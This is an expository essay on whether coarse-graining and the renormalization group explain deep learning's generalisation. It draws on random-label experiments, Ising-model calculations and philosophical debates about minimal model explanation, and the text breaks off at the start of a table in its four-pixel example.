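# Coarse-Graining, the Renormalization Group and the Explanation of Deep Learning's Success

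## What is the puzzle about deep learning that coarse-graining is meant to solve?

Deep learning fits very flexible functions, called deep neural networks, to large sets of examples. These networks label photographs, transcribe speech and write text, and they often do it well on inputs that were not used in the fitting. Why they do so well is an open question, and one family of answers borrows an idea from physics. A litre of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, yet a few quantities such as temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its behaviour. Physicists reach this simpler description by *coarse-graining*, which means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables, so that many detailed states count as the same. These answers propose that a deep network does something like this to its input, and that this explains its success.

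### A network and its errors

The running example is an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels and has one of ten labels (airplane, car, bird, cat and so on). Every pixel has three colour values, so a photograph is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The classifier takes in that list and returns a label.

The layers sit between the input and the label. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, often one that turns negative values into zero. The results are the input to the next layer. The last layer gives ten scores, and the label with the highest score is the answer. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write the network as $f(x;\theta)$ in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. This function is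 a composition of simple linear and nonlinear transformations, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the weights (the network's parameters).

Training starts from random weights. A loss function $L(\theta)$ measures how badly the network's answers match the labels, and each training step moves the weights a little way downhill:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

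Here $\eta$ sets the step size. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of images, which makes the method *stochastic* gradient descent. The network learns to recognize a cat from these images without anyone programming in a description of one.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The *training error* is the fraction of the training images that the network mislabels. The *test error* is the same fraction for the test images, and it estimates the true risk, which is the probability of mislabelling a new image from the same source. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, define the *generalisation gap* as the difference between true risk and training error. A small gap isn't enough, since a network that mislabels half of all images, both training and new, can have a gap of zero. Generalisation here means good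 performance on new inputs from the same source as the training data. This excludes adversarial examples, which are images slightly and deliberately altered to make a network err.

### More weights than examples

A small version of Inception, an image-classification network, has 1,649,402 weights. With 50,000 training images, that is about 33 weights per image. Traditional statistical advice is to avoid having so many adjustable parameters relative to the data, because the model can overfit. For example, a curve with as many free coefficients as data points can pass through every point but swing wildly between them, which makes it useless for prediction.

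Classical learning theory makes the worry exact. It looks at the whole class $H$ of functions that the network could compute under some setting of its weights, and asks how flexible that class is. The usual name for this flexibility is *capacity*. One measure of it, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If capacity is low compared with the number of examples, then with high probability training error is close to true risk for every function in the class at once, whatever the source of the data. For a finite class the bound is simple. With $n$ examples, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

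$$\text{true risk} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln |H| + \ln (1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the small Inception network with each weight stored in 32 bits, $\ln|H|$ is about 36.6 million and $n$ is 50,000, so the square root is roughly 19. The bound therefore guarantees only that the error rate is at most 19, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

An empty guarantee is not a prediction that the networks will fail. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the theorems are still true, but networks of this size don't meet their conditions. The theorems also have to hold for every possible source of data. Batterman and Woodward, in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, think that this generality is the problem. The theory restricts the class of functions but assumes nothing about the distribution of the data, while real photographs are far from arbitrary.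 Either way, the theory doesn't explain why the networks get good test scores.

### The random-label experiment

One could reply that, in practice, gradient descent may only ever reach a small, well-behaved subset of those weight settings. The *effective* capacity would then be low, and the classical explanation would still hold.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this reply in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained standard networks twice each, once on the true labels and once on a copy of the data in which every training label was random. The images, the network and the training settings stayed the same. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a network can reach low training error on them only by memorising which label goes with which image. The table gives percentage accuracy for runs without explicit regularizers (methods meant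 to prevent overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights).

| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
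| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 per cent on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. So the networks memorised the random labels almost completely and necessarily did no better than chance on the test images. Training took only slightly longer than on the true labels. The networks also reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise.

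This rules out the reply, because training can reach functions that fit pure noise, so effective capacity is high too. The classical account can't attribute generalisation to regularizers either. Random cropping and a weight penalty raised the small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, which is a useful gain, but the network already generalised without them.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. Training error still went to zero however many labels they randomised, while test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the proportion increased. The same network learned whatever real pattern remained and memorised the exceptions.

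Ten years on, researchers disagree about how much of this is still a mystery. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, says very little of it is. Much simpler models behave the same way, for instance a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of the term. He also points to an old bound which replaces $\ln|H|$ with $\ln(1/P(h))$, where $P$ is a weighting over functions, fixed before anyone looks at the data, that favours those with short descriptions. What counts then is how far the trained network compresses. For 50,000 images the square root falls below one half once the network fits into about 4.5 kilobytes, against 6.6 megabytes for the raw weights of the small Inception. This is achievable: Wilson cites a bound of 16.6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters, at 95 per cent confidence. A network that has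 memorised 50,000 random labels can't get there, because the labels alone carry about 21 kilobytes of information, and at that size the square root is already above 1. (He also notes that large language models in many cases do not have more parameters than training data, so the puzzle in its parameter-counting form is mostly about networks like image classifiers.)

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen weighting, which is a substantive assumption about the learning problem. They call the debate "far from settled". Both sides seem partly right. The bound is valid without the assumption, and it does separate the network trained on true labels from the one trained on random labels. But it doesn't explain why a network that fits real photographs can be so much simpler than its number of weights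 suggests. Coarse-graining is one candidate explanation.

### Averaging blocks of pixels

A black-and-white image of 4 by 4 pixels has 16 variables, each 0 for white or 1 for black. If we divide the image into four blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and replace each block with its average, we get a coarser image with 4 variables.

There are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ fine images. Each block average can be 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, so there are $5^4 = 625$ coarse images. Some coarse images correspond to many more fine images than others. A block with average 0 can arise in one way, a block with average ¼ in four ways and a block with average ½ in six. The all-white coarse image therefore corresponds to a single fine image, while the uniformly grey one, with ½ in every block, corresponds to $6^4 = 1{,}296$. At 32 by 32 pixels there are 256 blocks, and the uniformly grey coarse image corresponds to $6^{256}$ fine images,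 about $10^{199}$.

Averaging loses the arrangement of black pixels within each block. The six half-black blocks, which have the left, right, top, bottom or one of the two diagonals black, all average to the same value, so a fine vertical stripe and a fine horizontal stripe look identical. This does no harm if the task is to tell a truck from a frog by its outline, but it removes the information needed to tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones.

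Batterman and Woodward discuss the same operation on real photographs and compare it to the way physicists average blocks of neighbouring atomic magnets. This averaging is one part of the renormalization group, which repeats it and tracks how a physical model's parameters change with scale.

### The proposed explanation

Most of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph of a cat record things that don't matter to the label, such as the exact texture of the fur or the noise in the camera. If the classifier works by coarse-graining, it discards this detail gradually, as early layers combine neighbouring pixels into local features and later layers combine those into larger ones. The few large-scale features that remain determine the label. A new photograph of a cat differs from those in the training set mainly in the discarded details, so the network labels it a cat too. Training only has to get the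 few remaining features right, which would explain how 50,000 examples can be enough to set 1.6 million weights.

Sources differ in how strongly they make this claim. Quanta Magazine's *A Common Logic to Seeing Cats and Cosmos* told general readers that physicists, computers and brains may use the same procedure to pick out important features. De Mello Koch's *A coarse graining perspective of deep learning* makes the modest claim that deep learning "can also be viewed as" a form of averaging or coarse-graining. *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group (2022)* goes much further, concluding that deep networks perform well because they do the same thing as the renormalization group. Its proof covers one example, based on the one-dimensional Ising model (a row of magnets, each pointing up or down and interacting with its neighbours).

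Reducing many inputs to few outputs can't be what makes a network generalise. Every classifier that turns an image's 3,072 numbers into one of ten labels coarse-grains in this sense, including the network that memorised random labels, which is right only one time in ten on new images. The explanation has to cover which details the network discards and why it discards those details in particular.

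### Three different questions

The proposal also runs together three things that need separate explanations. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish them as the problems of representation, optimisation and generalisation.

The question of representation is whether any setting of the weights gives the right function. For the training images alone, this is almost trivial. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can produce any labelling of $n$ points with $d$ coordinates each. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception. The question becomes hard only when it includes images outside the training set. Coarse-graining can help here, since a stack of layers that each combine neighbouring values is a natural way to compute large-scale features from small-scale ones. But this kind of argument shows only that suitable weights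 exist.

A coarse-graining account has to explain why training finds large-scale features. Very many weight settings fit the training images perfectly, yet gradient descent ends at one that ignores fur texture and not at one that uses it to memorise individual cats. Successful training is not itself evidence for the account, because gradient descent also reached zero training error on random labels, where there were no large-scale features to find. Zhang and colleagues conclude that whatever makes these networks easy to train must be different from whatever makes them generalise. The layout of the layers clearly has some influence on which weight setting training reaches. The fully connected network in the table has slightly more weights than the small Inception and fits the training set equally well, but it scores 52 per cent on the test images against Inception's 86. Inception's layers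 apply small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels, while nothing in the fully connected network's layout distinguishes neighbouring pixels from distant ones. Simon and colleagues consider it plausible that deep learning is biased towards simple functions that generalise well, but say that only a close study of the training process will show how the bias arises.

Generalisation, the third problem, depends on the data as well as on the network. Suppose training produces a network that keeps the large-scale features and drops the rest. It will label new photographs correctly only if photographs with the same large-scale features nearly always belong to the same class. Whether they do depends on the objects photographed and the cameras used, so a theorem about the network's layers can't establish it. If the labels in CIFAR-10 had depended on whether the finest stripes in a picture ran vertically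 or horizontally, a network that began by averaging 2 by 2 blocks of pixels would have lost the information it needed to assign them.

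## How does the renormalization group show that most microscopic details do not matter?

For certain physical systems, the renormalization group gives a reason to think that the detail lost in coarse-graining is unimportant, whereas averaging blocks of pixels in a picture does not. Physicists developed it largely to understand magnets and fluids near their critical points, and its standard example is a model of a magnet that one can partly work through by hand.

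### The Ising model and block spins

The *Ising model* is a lattice of spins, each either up ($s=+1$) or down ($s=-1$). Only neighbouring spins interact. A pair of neighbours has energy $-J$ if the two agree and $+J$ if they disagree. A configuration is one complete assignment of ups and downs, and at temperature $T$ its probability is

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(K\sum_{\text{neighbours}} s_i s_j\Big), \qquad K = \frac{J}{k_B T}$$

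Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. $K$ is the model's only *coupling*, a parameter that sets the strength of one kind of interaction. At $K=0$ the spins are independent coin tosses. A large $K$ (strong interaction or low temperature) makes large aligned regions likely.

On a square lattice the model has a critical temperature $T_c$ given by $k_BT_c/J \approx 2.269$, or $K_c \approx 0.441$. Without an external magnetic field, most spins point the same way below $T_c$, while up and down spins balance above it. The correlation between two spins falls off with their distance $r$ roughly as $e^{-r/\xi}$, and the correlation length $\xi$ grows without limit as the temperature approaches $T_c$. At $T_c$ there are aligned patches of every size, so studying a small piece of the lattice isn't enough to understand the whole.

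In 1966 the physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed dividing the lattice into blocks and replacing each block with one *block spin*, which points in the direction of the majority of its spins. This is the pixel averaging of the previous section, except that it keeps only the sign of the average. Kadanoff argued that near the critical point the block spins behave like another Ising model, with a slightly different temperature and field. He couldn't derive this from the original model, and he recalls in *Innovations in Statistical Physics* (2014) that for six years nobody could finish the argument. The physicist Kenneth Wilson then turned it into a general method.

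One renormalization step has three parts:

1. Sum out the fine variables. For each configuration of the coarse spins, add up the probabilities of all the fine configurations that lead to it.
2. Rescale. The coarse spins are farther apart by some factor $b$, so measure all lengths in units of the new spacing.
3. Read off the new couplings. Find the couplings with which a model of the coarse spins alone would give them the probabilities from part 1.

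Block averaging simplifies a picture, but it provides only the coarse spins in part 1. The other two parts are needed to describe how a model's parameters depend on scale.

### A chain of spins, worked through

In one dimension the calculation is exact. The easiest way to sum out variables there is *decimation*, which keeps every second spin and sums over the rest. Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, give the full derivation. Take three neighbours $s_1, s_2, s_3$. The middle spin appears in only two factors of the probability, and summing over its two values gives

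$$\sum_{s_2=\pm1} e^{Ks_1s_2}\,e^{Ks_2s_3} = 2\cosh\big(K(s_1+s_3)\big)$$

This is $2\cosh 2K$ if $s_1$ and $s_3$ agree and 2 if they disagree. A direct interaction between $s_1$ and $s_3$ with coupling $K'$ would give $Ae^{K'}$ and $Ae^{-K'}$ in the two cases, for some constant $A$. The ratios match if $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$, which is the same as

$$\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2$$

The constant $A$ multiplies every probability equally, so it cancels. The square appears because decimation makes spins that were two places apart into neighbours. In the original chain, the correlation between neighbouring spins is $\tanh K$, and the correlation between spins two places apart is $\tanh^2 K$.

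Starting from $K=1$, the coupling runs like this:

| Steps | Spacing, in original units | $K$ | $\tanh K$ | Probability that neighbours agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The magnet itself does not change during these steps. Levy (2026) stresses in *From Qubit to Qubit* that the temperature stays the same while the effective coupling between the remaining spins changes. The correlation length in metres also stays the same, and its numerical value halves at each step only because the unit of length doubles.

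A *fixed point* is a value of the coupling that a step leaves unchanged. The chain has two, $K^*=0$ and $K^*=\infty$, and every other value moves towards zero. A very cold chain takes longer. One that starts at $K=10$ needs 28 steps to reach about the value that the chain in the table reaches after two. So any chain above absolute zero looks like independent coin tosses from far enough away.

Levy also gives the physical reason. A break between a stretch of ups and a stretch of downs raises the energy by $2J$, however long the chain is. But the break can sit at any of about $N$ places in a chain of $N$ spins, so the gain in entropy grows like $\ln N$ and eventually outweighs the increase in energy. Long chains therefore always contain breaks, which destroy long-range order. The chain has no critical point at any finite temperature, and no fixed point at a finite, non-zero coupling. We need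 two dimensions to see how microscopic details stop mattering at a critical point.

### One coupling becomes many

Suppose we remove every second spin of a square lattice, in a checkerboard pattern. Each removed spin has four surviving neighbours, and summing over it gives $2\cosh(K(s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4))$. This takes three values, depending on whether the four neighbours all agree, split three to one, or split two and two. A nearest-neighbour coupling alone can't reproduce all three. At $K = K_c$, an exact match needs a coupling of 0.27 between nearest neighbours on the new lattice, 0.14 between next-nearest neighbours (across the diagonal of a square), and −0.04 for the product of the four spins around a square.

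One step has turned one coupling into three, and later steps generate infinitely many more. The model is now a point in a space with one axis for each possible coupling. Efrati, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics*, write the list of couplings as $\mathbf{K}$ and a renormalization step as a function:

$$\mathbf{K}' = \mathcal{R}(\mathbf{K}), \qquad \mathbf{K}^* = \mathcal{R}(\mathbf{K}^*)$$

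The second equation defines a fixed point. A step divides the correlation length $\xi$, in lattice units, by $b$. At a fixed point, the step leaves the model unchanged, so $\xi = \xi/b$, which is possible only if $\xi$ is zero or infinite. The fixed points with infinite $\xi$ describe critical behaviour.

### What grows and what shrinks

Close to a fixed point, a small change in the old couplings produces a proportional change in the new ones. The constants of proportionality form a matrix, with entries $\partial K'_i/\partial K_j$, and the eigenvectors of this matrix are the combinations of couplings that don't mix with each other. If $u$ is the deviation from the fixed point along one such combination, a step changes it to

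$$u' = b^{\,y}\,u$$

for some number $y$ that belongs to that combination. The factor has to be a power of $b$ because rescaling by $b_1$ and then by $b_2$ must have the same effect as rescaling once by $b_1b_2$.

Let $b=2$, and let two deviations both start at 0.01. If the first has $y=1$, it doubles at every step, so five steps multiply it by 32 and it reaches 0.32. If the other has $y=-2$, it shrinks to a quarter at every step, so five steps divide it by 1,024 and it ends up at about 0.00001. By then each coarse spin stands for a block only 32 spins wide. (The linear rule also stops being accurate once the growing deviation is no longer small.)

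Couplings with $y>0$ are *relevant* and couplings with $y<0$ are *irrelevant*. Physicists use the same words for the corresponding terms in the energy, which they call operators. If $y=0$, the coupling is *marginal*, and the linear calculation doesn't determine whether it grows or shrinks.

The critical fixed point of the two-dimensional Ising model has exactly two relevant couplings. They are the relative distance from the critical temperature, $t=(T-T_c)/T_c$, with $y_t=1$, and the external magnetic field $h$, with $y_h=15/8$. The next-nearest-neighbour and four-spin couplings are irrelevant, though they shift the critical temperature.

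These two numbers determine how the magnet behaves near $T_c$. For example, the total free energy doesn't change in a step, but the number of spins falls by a factor $b^d$ in $d$ dimensions. It follows that the magnetization per spin obeys

$$m(t,h) = b^{\,y_h-d}\, m\big(b^{\,y_t}t,\; b^{\,y_h}h\big)$$

This holds for any $b$. Set $h=0$ and choose $b=|t|^{-1/y_t}$, which is the amount of coarse-graining that brings the deviation in temperature up to size 1. Then, below the critical temperature,

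$$m \propto |t|^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{d-y_h}{y_t} = \frac{2-15/8}{1} = \frac18$$

The power $\beta$ is a *critical exponent*. The same argument gives $\xi \propto |t|^{-\nu}$ with $\nu = 1/y_t = 1$, and similar formulas for the specific heat and for the response to a small field.

### Why fluids and magnets behave alike

Two materials with different atoms and different interactions start at different points in the space of couplings. Tuning each material to its own critical point sets its relevant deviations to zero. The remaining deviations are irrelevant and shrink, so both models approach the same fixed point. The exponents depend only on the behaviour of $\mathcal{R}$ near that point, so they are the same for both materials. This agreement is called *universality*, and systems that share a fixed point form a universality class.

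Levy compares three two-dimensional models, one on a square lattice, one on a triangular lattice, and one on a square lattice with an added next-nearest-neighbour interaction. All three have $\beta = 1/8$ and $\nu = 1$, but their critical temperatures differ. For example, $k_BT_c/J$ is 2.269 for the square lattice and about 3.641 for the triangular one. Microscopic details therefore affect large-scale behaviour here by setting the temperature at which the magnet loses its order, but they don't change the exponent $\beta$, which describes how the order disappears near that temperature.

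The liquid–gas transition fits the same scheme. We can divide a fluid into small cells and call each cell "up" if it is dense and "down" if it is thin. The difference in density between liquid and vapour then corresponds to the magnetization, and it vanishes at the fluid's critical point, where the two become indistinguishable. In three dimensions the exponent $\beta$ is about 0.326, both for this density difference and for a magnet whose spins can point only up or down along one axis. Water molecules and iron atoms have almost nothing in common at small scales, but these differences enter through irrelevant couplings.

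The theory also identifies which microscopic details do matter. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) explains that, under the universality hypothesis Griffiths and Kadanoff formulated in 1971, critical behaviour depends on the symmetry of the possible spins. It also depends on the number of spatial dimensions. For example, $\beta$ is about 0.369 in a three-dimensional magnet whose spins can turn in every direction.

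### What makes this an explanation

Whether a coupling is irrelevant depends on the fixed point, and it takes a calculation or an exact solution to find out. The general idea that averaging washes out small details is not enough. Levy warns that "plausibility is not proof" when discussing the four-spin coupling, which one would expect block averaging to remove because it concerns short-range structure.

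The renormalization argument makes that calculation possible because it specifies everything the calculation needs, namely the variables (the spins and block spins), the transformation ($\mathcal{R}$, for a stated blocking rule and a stated $b$) and the large-scale quantities (the critical exponents and a few others like them). The sign of each $y$ is then a result that could have come out the other way. A magnetic field acts on each spin separately, so it is at least as local as the four-spin coupling, but a step with $b=2$ multiplies it by about 3.7. Someone relying on the intuition that local details wash out would have wrongly expected the field to shrink. The philosophers Batterman and Rice also build on this derivation of which details drop out in their account of minimal model explanation.

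The renormalization argument has been fully derived for the chain. For the square lattice, Kadanoff assumed that the extra couplings decay, and the exact values $y_t=1$ and $y_h=15/8$ come from Lars Onsager's 1944 solution of the model, which doesn't use renormalization. Kenneth Wilson's method made it possible to calculate exponents for models that nobody can solve exactly, but almost always with approximations. Efrati and colleagues compare two families of approximation on two-dimensional models. A method from the 1970s gives reasonably accurate exponents even in its simplest version. A newer one gives satisfactory exponents for temperature, but its exponents for the magnetic field don't agree well with the known values.

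The mathematics also has a gap. Summing out variables always turns one probability distribution into another, but on an infinite lattice the new distribution may not correspond to any well-behaved set of couplings. In that case part 3 of the step can't be carried out, and $\mathcal{R}$ doesn't exist there. *Pathology-Free Real-Space Renormalization Group Theory on an Inverse Limit Space* (Arz, 2026) reviews the known failures, which occur mainly at low temperature. It is still not known whether $\mathcal{R}$ is well defined at the critical point. Mathematicians have proved a number of the theory's predictions, usually by other means. I would still call the physicists' argument a derivation because its results agree so well with exact solutions, though it contains an unproved step.

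### Couplings are not configurations

The quantity that shrinks under renormalization is a coupling, which belongs to a model of an *ensemble*, meaning all the possible configurations together with their probabilities. A single configuration has no coupling. The row up, up, down, up can occur at $K=1$ and at $K=0.1$, with different probabilities, so the four spins alone do not determine $K$. A small change in the four-spin coupling slightly changes the probability of every configuration, whereas flipping one spin replaces one configuration with another and leaves all the couplings unchanged. The exponent $y$ describes only changes in the coupling.

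For the same reason, the variables that a step sums out are not "irrelevant" in the technical sense. In the chain, $s_1$ and $s_3$ interact only through the middle spin. If we deleted that spin without summing over it, $s_1$ and $s_3$ would be independent, with $K'=0$. Summing over it gives $K'=0.66$ when $K=1$, so its effect remains in the new coupling.

The decay of a coupling also does not guarantee that a coarse variable is insensitive to a fine one. Suppose each 3 by 3 block of spins is replaced by a single block spin, set by majority vote. If a block has five up spins and four down spins, flipping one of the up spins reverses the block spin. Now suppose that this block belongs to a 3 by 3 group of blocks that also splits five to four in favour of up, and so on for five levels. The top block spin then summarises $9^5 = 59{,}049$ spins, and flipping that same up spin reverses it. Such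 a configuration may be very improbable, but it is still possible when all the irrelevant couplings shrink exactly as predicted.

The two senses of "irrelevant" are easy to confuse. *Why Unsupervised Deep Networks Generalize* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and de Mello Koch, 2020) argues that trained networks carry out renormalization. It first uses "irrelevant" for couplings that decay and later for patterns within spin configurations that a network discards.

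### Couplings that shrink and still matter

Even for couplings, decay isn't quite enough. Add an irrelevant coupling $u$ to the formula for the magnetization, with no outside field:

$$m(t,u) = b^{\,y_h-d}\, m\big(b^{\,y_t}t,\; b^{\,y_u}u\big)$$

With $b=|t|^{-1/y_t}$ as before, the last argument goes to zero as the temperature approaches $T_c$. The earlier calculation of $\beta$ left it out, which is legitimate only if $m$ approaches a finite, non-zero value as its last argument goes to zero. The physicist Michael Fisher called couplings that fail such a condition *dangerous irrelevant variables*.

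The standard example is an Ising-like magnet in more than four dimensions, which no material can realise but which is well defined mathematically. Describe it by a smooth field $\phi$, the local average of the spins, with free energy

$$f = \tfrac12 t\phi^2 + u\phi^4, \qquad u>0$$

Above four dimensions, fluctuations don't alter the exponents, so minimising $f$ over $\phi$ is enough to find them. For $t<0$ the minimum is at $\phi = \sqrt{|t|/4u}$, so the magnetization grows as $|t|^{1/2}$ and the true $\beta$ is 1/2. But if $u=0$, $f$ has no minimum, because it falls without limit as $\phi$ grows.

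*A new critical exponent koppa and its logarithmic counterpart koppa-hat* (2014) lists the exponents at the fixed point that governs this case: $y_t=2$, $y_h=1+d/2$ and $y_u=4-d$. In five dimensions $y_u=-1$, so $u$ halves at every step with $b=2$ and is irrelevant by definition. But ignoring it gives $\beta = (5-3.5)/2 = 3/4$, which is wrong because the magnetization contains a factor $1/\sqrt{u}$. By the time coarse-graining has brought $t$ up to size 1, $u$ has shrunk to $u|t|^{1/2}$, so this factor contributes $|t|^{-1/4}$. Including it gives the correct exponent, $\beta = 3/4-1/4=1/2$.

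*Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* cites rigorous proofs that the relations between exponents obtained by ignoring $u$ fail for Ising-like models above four dimensions. *Phase transitions above the upper critical dimension* (2022) quotes Fisher's view that the renormalization framework survives intact, and that the mistake was to overlook the possible singular behaviour of functions like $m$. The problem also occurs in three dimensions, where temperature is the dangerously irrelevant variable in an Ising model with a random field at each site.

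Whether a coupling is dangerous also depends on the quantity being calculated. In the $\phi^4$ model, the specific heat below $T_c$ is proportional to $1/u$, so $u$ cannot be set to zero there. The susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnetization responds to a small field, is $1/t$ above $T_c$ and $1/(2|t|)$ below it. Neither expression contains $u$, and *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension* (2024) accordingly classes $u$ as dangerous for the specific heat and harmless for the susceptibility.

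## What must an explanation show about the details it leaves out?

Every explanation leaves out details, usually harmlessly. An account of a car crash can mention the wet road and omit the colour of the car. But a coarse-graining explanation of deep learning omits most of the detail, including nearly all of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph. The renormalization argument for universality also omits a great deal, but physicists can calculate which details drop out. Philosophers of science disagree about whether an explanation needs something like that calculation.

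### Models that are false and still work

Water consists of molecules that move in any direction at almost any speed. A *lattice gas automaton* replaces them with identical particles on a hexagonal grid. At each time step, every particle moves one site along its direction of travel, and particles that meet scatter by a fixed rule that conserves their number and total momentum. Averaging over patches of the grid gives a smooth density and flow. In a pipe, the momentum of this flow has a parabolic profile, as in a real fluid that flows slowly and smoothly.

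It would be natural to say that the lattice gas explains the flow of water because it has certain features in common with water. Batterman and Rice, in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), reject this answer, which they call a common features account. Many features of the lattice gas are wrong, and a list of the ones it gets right doesn't tell us why the wrong ones are harmless. They argue that such a model explains only with the help of an account of why the details that distinguish the systems don't matter. A *minimal model explanation*, in their sense, is an explanation by a highly simplified model backed by a demonstration of this kind. It has to answer three questions:

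- Why are the shared features necessary for the behaviour?
- Why do the remaining details make no difference to it?
- Why do such different systems have these features in common?

Batterman and Rice answer these questions with a method from the renormalization group. They apply a transformation that removes detail to a large space of possible systems, including ones that don't exist. Details that differ between members of a universality class can't matter for the behaviour they share. For fluids, Batterman and Rice say the features that remain are locality, conservation and symmetry. Lattice gas models show why symmetry matters. An earlier model used square cells, and its large-scale flow depended on the direction of the grid lines. A hexagonal grid has enough rotational symmetry to remove this effect from the equations of slow flow.

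### Lange's three objections

The philosopher Marc Lange criticized this account in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015), and McKenna defended it in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2021).

Lange's objection about asymmetry is that if the lattice gas explains the water because both belong to one class, the water should also explain the lattice gas, yet scientists never explain a simple model by pointing to a messy real fluid. McKenna replies that neither system explains the other. The pattern to be explained is that so many different fluids flow alike, and the explanation is the demonstration that their differences don't matter. This answers the objection, but Batterman and Rice write about the explanatory power of the models themselves, and on McKenna's reading the model is just one more member of the class that happens to be easy to compute. Similarly, a toy network that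 behaves like a large one would not yet explain the large one, because someone would still have to show that the differences between them are harmless.

Lange also argues that the account is an example of the kind it was meant to replace, because reaching the same fixed point is itself a feature that all members of the class share. McKenna accepts that this can be called a common feature, but he denies that it specifies how accurately the model must represent the fluid, and he points out that it explains nothing without an account of how the transformation removes detail. Much of this disagreement is about what to call a common feature. A more serious worry is that it would be empty to say that systems behave alike because they belong to the class of systems that behave alike. The explanation for magnets avoids this problem because physicists can calculate, at least approximately, where a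 model will flow from its couplings, without first measuring its exponents. Putting two networks in one class because both generalise would not explain why they generalise.

The remaining objection is that Batterman and Rice ask for too much. Lange writes that an explanation of fluid behaviour by a symmetry is "not rendered void or incomplete" by leaving open why the symmetry holds. McKenna answers that without that wider explanation we couldn't tell whether the match between the lattice gas and the fluid is just a helpful coincidence, or how far we can rely on it.

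Lange and McKenna each seem right about a different question. Lange is right that we needn't know why different systems share their features. The conservation of angular momentum explains why a skater spins faster when she pulls her arms in, even if we don't know why angular momentum is conserved. But McKenna is right about the omitted details. If we have no idea why the shape of water molecules makes no difference to the flow, we have little reason to expect the lattice gas to keep matching water in a wider pipe. The explanation should also show that the features it retains are necessary, since a feature we could remove without changing the flow explains nothing about it.

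Povich argues in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) that the renormalization group can't answer the three questions by itself. This is plausible for the question of why the features are shared. The calculation starts from a space of models that already have local interactions and certain symmetries, so it can't explain why real materials belong in that space.

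### Conditional irrelevance

"Makes no difference" still needs a definition, preferably one that also applies where nobody has a renormalization calculation. The philosopher James Woodward gives one based on an interventionist idea of causation, in which $X$ causes $Y$ if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. An intervention is an idealised experiment that changes $X$ and can affect $Y$ only through $X$.

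Let $E$ be the outcome to be explained, let $L_1, \dots, L_n$ be a large number of detailed variables, and let $U$ be a much smaller set of coarse variables. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, sets three conditions:

1. The detailed variables matter. Some interventions on them change $E$.
2. The coarse variables matter. Some interventions on $U$ change $E$.
3. Hold $U$ at a fixed value by intervention, and then change the $L_i$ by further interventions in any way that is consistent with that value. $E$ doesn't change.

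If all three hold, the detailed variables are *conditionally irrelevant* to $E$, given $U$. In a gas, the detailed variables are the positions and momenta of the molecules, six numbers for each molecule and more than $10^{24}$ in all. They certainly affect the pressure. But once temperature and volume are fixed, rearranging the molecules in ways that leave both unchanged makes almost no difference to it. (Exceptions exist, such as all the molecules moving in parallel, but they make up a vanishingly small fraction of the arrangements.)

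Whether an explanation can leave out a detail depends on the outcome being explained. Temperature and volume may account well for the pressure of a gas, but explaining its specific heat requires quantum mechanics.

Woodward regards complete irrelevance as a limiting case and allows weaker versions. One could require condition 3 to hold only for almost all values of the variables, or only for the most likely values. One could also accept a small remaining effect of the detailed variables, provided that $U$ accounts for most of the variance in $E$ that they account for. He notes that each relaxation has a drawback, because setting $U$ to a given value then no longer has one definite effect.

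### Four pixels

Suppose an image has four pixels $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Two classifiers each compute a score for the image and label it "bright" if that score exceeds 0.5. Classifier A's score is the mean of the pixels, and classifier B's is the mean plus $0.3(x_1 - x_2)$.

| Image | Mean | A's score and label | B's score and label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
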